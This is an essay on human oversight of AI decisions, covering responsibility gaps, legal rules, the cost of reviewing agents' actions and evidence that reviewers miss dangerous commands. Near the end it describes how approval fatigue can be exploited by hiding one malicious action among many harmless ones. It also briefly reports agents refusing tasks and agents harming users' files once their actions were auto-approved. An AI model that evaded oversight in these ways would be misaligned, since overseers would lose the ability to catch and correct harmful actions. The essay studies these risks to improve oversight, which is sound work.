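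Even a well-meaning adviser causes trouble if everyone uses the same one. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran their agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a board hires ten analysts and they disagree about whether to extend the service, the board learns that the answer depends on assumptions it ought to discuss. If all ten follow the same agent, the board gets ten matching reports and no sign that those assumptions need discussion. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, including in AI safety research.

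The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and almost a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The hidden instruction probably made the agent push harder than usual for one side, though the 91% figure suggests that an agent without instructions also has firm preferences. The most important limit for this argument is that the analysts had no stake in the cooperative, and the priorities belonged to a fictional board that had barely stated them. A pharmacist who has seen a ward run out of antibiotics might defend her priorities more stubbornly than an analyst defends a weighting scheme, but the trial did not test this.

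### People as a restraint inside institutions

A broader version of the argument applies even when no one reviews an AI's proposals. In *Keep humans in the loop*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Shovelain and McKernon (2023) use "loop" for any system that people take part in, such as a supply chain, an army or a government. They worry about coordination failures, in which each party responds sensibly to its incentives and everyone ends up worse off. For example, countries that cut taxes to attract the rich may all end up with lower taxes than any of them wanted.

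Shovelain and McKernon ask why such failures don't happen constantly. Part of their answer is that there are people throughout the system. Workers object to things that will hurt themselves or others, managers respond to the objections, and regulators make companies account for harm to outsiders. Most people also feel some empathy for those they deal with. An army that needs soldiers can do only what enough of them are willing to do, a restraint that an army of autonomous machines lacks. Shovelain and McKernon therefore consider remote-controlled drones preferable to fully autonomous ones, even for people who dislike both.

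Shovelain and McKernon use a network diagram to explain what they would automate first. The diagram has a point for each person and a line between any two who deal with each other. A "leaf" is a person with only one line, and a "cut vertex" is a person whose removal would split the network into unconnected parts. They would automate leaves before well-connected cut vertices, because replacing a person who works alone removes little empathy from the system. They give data entry and machine maintenance as examples of solitary work.

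In the hospital group, a clerk who enters invoices and deals only with the finance officer is a leaf. The pharmacist talks to nurses, doctors and the purchasing manager. If she is the only link between the wards and the purchasing office, replacing her with the forecasting system would leave nobody in the office who knows how shortages affect patients. Where an organisation automates such a post anyway, Shovelain and McKernon want it to force a connection between the groups that the post linked. The nurses might get a direct line to the purchasing manager, much as a supermarket keeps a member of staff near its self-service checkouts.

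The diagram doesn't show who has the power to refuse, so a well-connected person with no discretion may restrain very little. A reader who replied to the essay suggested asking which tasks to automate instead of which roles, since people use their discretion within a role to make decisions more humane.

The harder objection is that institutions full of people have done terrible things. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment even after penicillin had become the standard cure. Doctors, nurses and officials took part at every stage. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected in 1966, but the study ended only after he went to the press in 1972. Shovelain and McKernon's own examples support this objection, since people filled every role in the governments that cut their taxes.

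Shovelain and McKernon anticipate part of this. They claim only that people limit the worst outcomes, not that people are selfless, and they say this restraint can also be lost when people stop caring about those outside their own group. That fits Tuskegee, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because an institution's good behavior can be credited to its people's restraint and its bad behavior to a failure of their empathy. Nobody can test whether an institution would have behaved worse without its staff.

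Buxtun's case supports a narrower claim, because his objection mattered only once he found someone outside the service who could act on it. For six years before that, he had the right priorities and worked inside the institution, but he didn't affect the outcome. Some AI agents in the teams that Shen and colleagues studied also objected to no effect, and single models in that study refused some tasks outright. Refusal is therefore not unique to people, although Shovelain and McKernon tend to assume in their essay that it is. But an organisation can retrain or replace an AI system that refuses, which it can't do to a former employee who is talking to a journalist.

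### What a person has to do for their priorities to count

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They suggest that people mark the points that need judgement and state their assumptions aloud. According to KIberblick, they also want organisations to determine which decisions need a person's own judgement and to set aside time for it. Turner proposes a standing instruction file that makes the agent list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

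Writing down a preference before seeing the AI's proposal keeps that proposal from becoming the anchor, but it is not enough. Analysts who had already taken a side usually gave it up when the AI disagreed, and the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' trial often dropped correct first answers. Telling the AI the preference can instead make the AI defer to the person. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study of 38 people and five models in which models often agreed with users more when they had information about them, although one model showed no significant change. A pharmacist who tells the system that she worries about shortages may get a forecast that simply agrees with her.

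A priority holds up better when it is written as a requirement than when it is left as an opinion. Suppose the pharmacist writes, before she sees any forecast, that the wards may run short in at most one month in 50, and that the hospital group will accept 400 expired vials a month to achieve this. She has said what she wants without saying how many vials she expects to order, so the system has no order figure to match. If she later changes the requirement, she has to do so openly, and her colleagues can ask why.

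Rival proposals help her discover what she wants. Few people know in advance how many expired vials they would accept to avoid a shortage. The system could let her compare an order of 4,300 vials, which has a 6% chance of running short, with one of 4,800, which has a 2% chance but from which 300 more vials would probably expire. A single proposal of 4,500 vials would look like a fact and hide the trade-off.

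Someone also has to choose which proposals appear, and two proposals from one system may leave out the same alternative, such as borrowing vials from another hospital. The research institute Ai2 heard a similar concern in interviews with 17 scientists about AI agents. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reports that researchers may need to know which sources an agent omitted, and that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on.

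The hospital group can check whether any of this works. It could change the pharmacist's stated requirement in a copy of the system and see whether the recommended order changes. If it doesn't, her requirement has no influence. It could also randomly choose which of two acceptable orders the system recommends, as in the trial. If the pharmacist picks each order about as often when it is recommended as when it isn't, the recommendation isn't influencing her choice. If she picks the recommended order 86% of the time, the random choice is largely setting the size of the hospital group's reserve.

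## The argument from responsibility and the right to a human decision

If the hospital group's forecasting system made fewer mistakes than any pharmacist and followed the staff's priorities exactly, accuracy and human priorities would be little reason to keep a person in the loop. Two other arguments would still apply, because they don't depend on people deciding better than machines. One is that somebody must be responsible for a decision. The other is that people owe one another a human decision on certain matters, such as punishment.

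### The responsibility gap

When a machine causes harm, people usually blame its operator or its manufacturer. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explains the choice between them in terms of control. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because the user had no reason to expect it.

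Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. The system also learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control over the machine to deserve the blame.

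In a footnote, Matthias rejects what the paper calls the "trivial solution", which is to have a person check each decision and take responsibility for it. Discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, Matthias remarks that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. But an AI can save an expert's time without replacing the expert. A better reason, given elsewhere in the paper, is that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than they do or acts too fast to follow, and signing off on its decisions doesn't restore the missing control.

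The responsibility gap may be narrower than Matthias thinks. The lift's manufacturer could predict that some passenger would be stranded, though not which one. Matthias answers that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. Yet people often hold others responsible for taking a risk without knowing whom it will harm, as with a haulage company that skips brake checks. On this view, the hospital group is responsible for its forecasting system's errors because it chose the system and decided how closely to check it.

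In war, whether a weapon is acceptable can depend on whether someone can be held responsible for what it does. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. The designers did not choose the act, because they built the weapon to make its own choices. The commander who sent it could not control which targets it picked. The weapon itself cannot be held responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. A just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

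Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A general might agree to answer for whatever the weapon does. The general wouldn't control any particular attack, so by Matthias's standard the blame would still be unfair. But the general would have volunteered for it and would have a strong motive not to deploy an untrustworthy weapon.

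### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments worried about autonomous weapons settled on the demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, without a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
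- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking concerns what a system would do if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A forecasting system that orders more antibiotics because it is winter, rather than because patients have infections, would likewise fail during a summer outbreak.

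Tracing builds on the familiar idea that a drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of a crash is still responsible for it, because of the earlier decision to drink. Likewise, someone who made an earlier decision about a machine can be responsible for what it does, provided that this one person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

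Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop without having meaningful control. Unlike some critics of autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a future weapon could be under meaningful control with nobody deciding on each attack. They doubted that the machines of 2018 qualified, or that commanders understood them well enough. Before launching such a weapon, a general would have to weigh, among other things, its accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, the risk of enemy tampering and whether staff could switch it off at once.

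Their account therefore supports having someone responsible for every significant step, but not necessarily having someone take part in each one. In the hospital group, the best candidate might be the chief pharmacist, if she chose the forecasting system, knows where it goes wrong and accepts that she will answer for a shortage. She could meet the tracing condition without seeing any of the orders, while a purchasing manager who signs them all might not meet it.

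Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon, which is why the commander is guilty.

### The moral crumple zone

A person in the loop can be blamed for a system's failure without having had control over the system. In 2019 the anthropologist M.C. Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology, in Elish's words, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Crootof, Kaminski and Price add in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that this also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, who may have been better placed to prevent the accident.

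Their examples include the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let one steering station take over from another unnoticed. A display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. After surveying its crews, it later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with a wheel and throttles.

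A person in a crumple zone can be partly at fault. In the 2018 Uber crash, both the inattentive driver and the car were at fault. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the driver, not Uber, bore the criminal and civil liability, despite criticism of the company's technology and safety culture.

Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The finance officer who pays for 6,000 vials has the power to hold the payment, but nothing on her screen suggests the order is wrong. If the hospital group disciplines her for the surplus, that will not correct the admissions records, which will count the ward twice again next month.

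### Clear responsibility and explainable decisions

Chiodo and colleagues argue that designers face an unavoidable trade-off between making responsibility clear and making decisions explainable. If a person only approves or chooses at the end, that person's contribution is clear, but the machine's earlier work remains hidden. If the machine queries the person many times along the way, each query reveals something about what the machine is doing. But the person's answers and the machine's calculations then become so entangled that it is hard to tell which caused a bad result.

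Good records don't fully solve this. Suppose the hospital group's cold store has room for 5,500 more vials. A clerk's typing error raises an order from 4,000 vials to 5,000, a pharmacist's allowance for a possible outbreak raises it to 6,000, and the 500 vials that don't fit spoil. If the hospital group removes either increase and reruns the process, the order is 5,000 vials and everything fits. The loss required both increases, so the reruns don't show how to divide the blame between the clerk and the pharmacist.

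People can often divide responsibility anyway. The clerk made a mistake, while the pharmacist made a reasonable allowance based on a stock count she had no reason to doubt. Responsibility depends on what each person knew and should have done, as well as on what each caused, so a record of what they saw at the time may settle who was responsible when the calculations cannot. A single signature can also make responsibility look clearer than it is, because it shows who approved an order but not who was at fault. In a crumple zone, responsibility looks clear but is assigned to the wrong person.

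Where nobody can establish the cause, Chiodo and colleagues look to British rulings on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had worked for several employers, and no one could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the highest court, made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the employers. Either rule would compensate the victims of an AI system without making anyone a scapegoat. The proportional rule would be hard to copy, however, because years of work roughly measure exposure to asbestos, and there is no similar measure for an answer typed into a machine.

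Compensation doesn't require a human in the loop. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and a law could make companies pay for their systems' errors whether or not anyone was careless. But money can't provide someone who can explain a decision and who has a personal reason to prevent the next bad one. Tracing is meant to secure that explanation and that motive, and a person who signs without understanding the decision can't offer either.

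### Decisions that people owe to one another

The second argument starts from the person a decision affects. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the AI, such as a judge, doctor or recruiter. Ji thinks it matters at least as much whether the person subject to the judgement can understand, question and influence it.

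Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a human decision shows respect simply because a human makes it, whereas an algorithm treats a person as an object, or as the sum of their data. In the weak version, the human is valuable for what they do, such as listening to an objection, giving reasons or noticing unusual circumstances.

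Michigan's MIDAS system, used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, shows what can happen without any of these. With no person involved, it flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The reviewers evidently helped, but the accused most needed a notice they would see and a chance to reply before they lost the money. A reviewer who never hears from them provides neither, while an automated system could at least send a proper notice. The weak version therefore supports a right to a hearing more directly than a right to a human reviewer.

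People can also show mercy by departing from a rule that fits a case badly. American federal judges have had more freedom to do this since the Supreme Court made their sentencing guidelines advisory, and they use it mostly to give shorter sentences. But the same freedom also allows irrelevant factors to influence decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile courts in which judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost.

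In 2019 the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a defence of human judgement that holds despite such findings. They argued that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgement, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror might one day be a defendant and has to decide with that in mind, but an AI system runs no such risk. This is a reason to keep human jurors even if a machine would reach more accurate verdicts. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would, however, accept machines that were as vulnerable to people as people are to them.

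Role-reversibility is often weak among people too. A wealthy judge who rules on evictions is unlikely ever to face one. If the point is that people who hold power should live under their own rules, it might be enough for the legislators who set a machine's rules to be subject to them, with no person involved in individual cases. The argument also fits some decisions better than others. It applies to criminal trials and perhaps to benefits or child custody, but not to a hospital's decision to order antibiotics, because no one is being judged.

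Aziz Huq, another law professor, doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examines several possible grounds for one, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none justifies it. Human minds are also opaque, and the reasons people give may be rationalisations. Huq instead proposes an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

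This reply is strong against the weak version of the dignity argument, because a machine might one day do the things that made the human valuable. It is weaker against role-reversibility. If a criminal verdict is a community's judgement on one of its own members, better calibration doesn't help, because the machine still isn't a member of that community. Huq's opponents can therefore accept all of his claims about accuracy, but they need to explain why a particular kind of decision is an exchange between people and not just a way of getting the right result.

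A similar dispute concerns killing in war. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, later argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers, or even show them disrespect. A published reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), counters that autonomous weapons are no different on this point from widely accepted ones. A missile crew that fires at map coordinates, for example, may know nothing about the people it kills. If the reply is right, the argument from respect cannot rule out autonomous weapons without also ruling out many existing ones.

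### Nine roles and the MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons for putting a person in the loop, including responsibility and dignity. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which reason they mean, so no one can tell whether the person is succeeding. The examples in the table apply their list to the hospital group.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
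| Corrective | To fix errors and bias, or fit a decision to the circumstances | A pharmacist spots the double-counted ward |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff order by telephone when the buying agent breaks down |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | The chief pharmacist explains why a ward received less than it requested |
| Dignitary | To treat the people affected with respect | A doctor tells a patient in person that a treatment has been refused |
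| Accountability | To bear responsibility | The purchasing manager answers for the contract |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risk | A signature satisfies an inspector |
| Friction | To slow the process down | A day's wait for approval gives others time to object |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a job | The finance officer keeps work that the payments agent could do |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | A clerk answers nurses' questions about deliveries |

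One person may have several roles, which can conflict. A manager cannot both slow down hasty purchases and clear 300 approvals by lunchtime. Some roles also have little to do with performance. If the manager's role is to slow purchases down, an approval step that delays every order by a day works as intended, even if the manager never finds a mistake.

Crootof and colleagues call the most common error in assigning these roles the "MABA-MABA trap". The initials stand for "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At", after the lists that engineers have used to divide work since Paul Fitts drew one up for air traffic control in 1951. Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to supply something an algorithm lacks, such as flexibility, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. The combination is a new system with its own problems, and it may pair a slow person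 with an inflexible machine.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how this happens. The instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. Working from this false and incomplete information, the staff took actions that uncovered the core, which looks like simple human error if the instruments are ignored.

A human decision-maker can show mercy or take responsibility only if the job allows it. A benefits officer with four minutes for each case is capable of hearing someone out but doesn't have the time. A legislature that wants people to get a hearing has to require an officer and also regulate the officer's caseload, training and powers.

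### How law and policy state the principle

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, found more than forty US government policies that require human involvement or oversight. Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that forbids a human in the loop, although the law professor Orly Lobel has proposed such bans for cases where a person would add error and bias. Four of the best-known rules ask for quite different things:

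| Rule | What it asks for | Approval, power to intervene, or something vaguer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Limits on significant decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing | A person with real influence on the decision or, under some exceptions, human intervention on request |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk systems that people can oversee effectively | Mainly the power to intervene |
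| US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Something vaguer for each attack, with senior approval for some types of weapon |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Human control over the decision to use them | Something vaguer |

Article 22 restricts what companies may do without a person in the loop, but doesn't order them to include one. The SCHUFA ruling extended this restriction to scores that lenders rely on heavily. Official guidance requires the human's involvement to be meaningful, which Chiodo and colleagues interpret as more than a power to accept or stop the machine's result. A company may leave the decision to a machine if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person affected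 can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A human may therefore become involved only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by allowing automation even where a human could have made the decision.

The AI Act requires developers to let overseers overrule or stop a high-risk system (human on the loop), but it generally doesn't require them to make the system wait for approval (human in the loop). The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from this requirement.

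Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, says most global companies must comply by December 2027. McClune also complains that the Act requires someone who can override an AI system, but the systems themselves penalise that person.

The American weapons directive is vague about individual attacks, but its 2023 version requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. This requirement resembles the tracing condition more than a human in the loop, because it places responsibility with people who decide about the weapon rather than about each target.

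At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not define control or provide any way to check it. A president who alone can order a launch might still rely on an AI system's warning that enemy missiles are on the way. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had gone further, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That wording covers the warning as well as the launch, but it was a statement of policy, which a later administration can change.

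## How much human attention approval at every step demands

If a law requires a person to take part in every decision, somebody has to supply that person's time. The minutes of review needed each hour equal the number of AI agents, times the significant steps each takes in an hour, times the minutes a reviewer spends on a step. A reviewer who needs three minutes for each step can keep up with 20 agents that each take one significant step an hour.

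### The arithmetic of review

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at the same time found it 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are pieces of text averaging roughly three-quarters of an English word.

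The table estimates what it would have taken for people to review this work as it happened. The numbers of agents, hours, messages and tokens are OpenAI's, and everything else is an assumption.

| What people review | Assumed reviewing speed | Person-hours | People reviewing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One significant step per agent per hour (880,000 steps) | 3 minutes a step | 44,000 | 500 |
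| Every message (2.7 million) | 10 seconds a message | 7,500 | 85 |
| Everything the agents wrote (130 billion tokens) | 250 words a minute | 6.5 million | 74,000 |

The 500 reviewers in the first row would have to work for 88 hours without sleep. Covering the job in eight-hour shifts would take 1,500 people. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved some of the agents from other problems partway through, but it would have to be far lower to make a practical difference. Smaller projects are manageable. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours on a related question about fluids without viscosity, and on the same assumptions, five reviewers at a time could have kept up.

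OpenAI's staff stepped in at only a few points. They chose the problems, gave different versions of them to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups. They didn't need to review each step because a computer could check the finished proof and a wrong step in a draft harms nobody. By contrast, an agent that moves money or deletes files may do damage before any final check.

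Ordinary businesses have fewer agents, but approving every action still takes a lot of time. Suppose the hospital group orders 500 medicines a month and its AI systems take 200 actions for each. At 30 seconds each, approving all 100,000 actions would take 833 hours a month, the full-time work of about five people. Approving only the 500 orders and 500 payments, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours. The hospital group could probably afford the five people, but it would be harder to keep them reading carefully through 60,000 lookups of stock and admissions records.

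### Waiting for the reviewer

Review also limits how much time AI can save. If a job takes 100 hours and 5 of them are human review, it will still take at least 5 hours however fast the AI does the rest, so AI can make the job at most 20 times faster.

This is an application of Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and describes how much a computer gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to human effort, with AI agents in place of processors. If h is the share of the original time that people need, and the AI becomes s times faster at the rest, then

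speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When h is 0.05, an AI that is 10 times faster makes the whole job 6.9 times faster. An AI that is 100 times faster makes it 16.8 times faster, and one that is 1,000 times faster makes it 19.6 times faster. Going from 100 to 1,000 times faster saves less than an hour.

The formula assumes that people and machines take turns. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which uses it to analyse chip design, points out that real work overlaps. A reviewer can check one part while the AI produces the next, which shortens the job even if the total work stays the same. But a faster AI may save no time if its output was already waiting for review. A company could also use faster agents to take on more jobs instead of finishing one job sooner. It would then need more reviewers, since 20 such jobs require 100 hours of review regardless of scheduling.

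Some decisions leave no time for a reviewer. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide to launch nuclear weapons, or that it shouldn't intercept incoming missiles. Altman was unsure about cases in between, such as a plane that seems to be on its way to bomb South Korea when there is no time to ask a person. Letting the system fire in such a case would require deciding how certain it must be first.

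Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that if a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever that costs. If engineers can't achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. A country under attack doesn't have that option, because the attacker sets the pace. Its officers can still decide beforehand when to switch on an automatic defence and what it may fire at.

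### How people respond to permission requests

Most approvals are less urgent, and the difficulty with these is attention. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which for a long time asked users by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests for many users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons, including that users approved 97% of permission requests.

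That rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. Plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because she wants the program to work differently, but she is unlikely to have a preference about how the agent searches a folder.

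Anthropic tested attention by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

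The testers stopped only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was defending a product change that lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They were not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The trial measured how many dangerous commands people caught, but not how many safe ones they refused.

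People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved actions one at a time blocked roughly 60% of the seven, about as many as an automated reviewer did. The session was short, and participants should have refused more than a third of the requests, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous request. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants also differed, but it suggests that people can review well when they often encounter requests they should refuse.

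Outside experiments, many users turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched permission checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

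The same problem arises outside coding. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical AI system that sorts students' requests for support, drafts replies and asks a member of staff to approve them. When dozens of cases are waiting, approving is the quickest way to clear the queue, especially if it takes one click and refusing requires a written justification.

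### Why attention fails

Bainbridge's paper, which is about people who supervise automated plants and aircraft, explains much of this behaviour. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, and with the job of watching the automation. Bainbridge thought this arrangement undermined three things the operator needs:

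- **Attention.** Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- **Awareness.** Operators who run a plant by hand carry a picture of its current state in their heads. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without it.
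- **Skill.** Physical skills fade without use, and so does knowledge. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire the same skills.

Bainbridge also thought part of the job was impossible even for an alert expert. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has only that same judgement to check the result with.

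A user who answers permission requests is busier than an operator watching a quiet display, but dangerous requests may be as rare as the signals the operator is watching for. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. After approving many similar requests, people stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. They lose track of what the agent is doing because it produces plans, messages and results faster than they can follow. As they do less of the work themselves, they become worse at judging it. Some software developers, for instance, have become so unfamiliar with the code they review that they struggle to fix simple problems.

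Mitchell and colleagues add that fatigue could make the agents harder to oversee. Developers often train AI systems on signs of users' approval. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce more summaries of that kind. Later users would then have even less reason to look further.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Approval fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but the testers may also have come to expect harmless requests, as someone who has seen 50 in a row has good reason to do. Neither explanation accounts for the roughly 83% of dangerous commands that the testers missed early in the session. Some may never have intended to review the commands closely, and others may not have recognised the danger. The evidence that overseers of AI agents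 lose skill is thinner, and much of it comes from people's own reports and findings about other kinds of automation.

People might also adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that the tasks are different, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user must authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. The difference between the tasks makes overseeing an agent harder than using a search engine, but people may still be able to learn it.

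An organisation may not notice that its reviewers have stopped checking what they approve, because an exhausted team's approval records may look the same as an attentive team's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can last a long time before any particular failure gets through.

### Whether more gates catch more errors

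If one reviewer misses most dangerous commands, an organisation might add more reviewers. Suppose three people each independently stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, and any of them can block a command. The chance that all three miss a given command is 0.864³, or 0.645, so together they stop about 35%. Matching the automated check's 89% would take about 15 such reviewers.

Reviewers who share blind spots do worse. Suppose 80% of dangerous commands look harmless to everyone, and each reviewer stops 68% of the rest. Each still stops 13.6% overall (0.68 × 0.2), but three of them together stop only 19%, and no number of reviewers can stop more than 20%. These figures are also optimistic because they depend on each reviewer trying as hard as if working alone. A finance officer who knows that two colleagues have already approved an order may look less closely.

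Asking the same reviewer to approve more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a system that scores the risk of each action an agent proposes and sends the riskier ones to a person. The simulated person judges the first 25 requests correctly. After that, the chance of a correct judgment falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%. When the system sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

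An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent most routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only about a quarter of them, the attack didn't start to work until the attacker had added around 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

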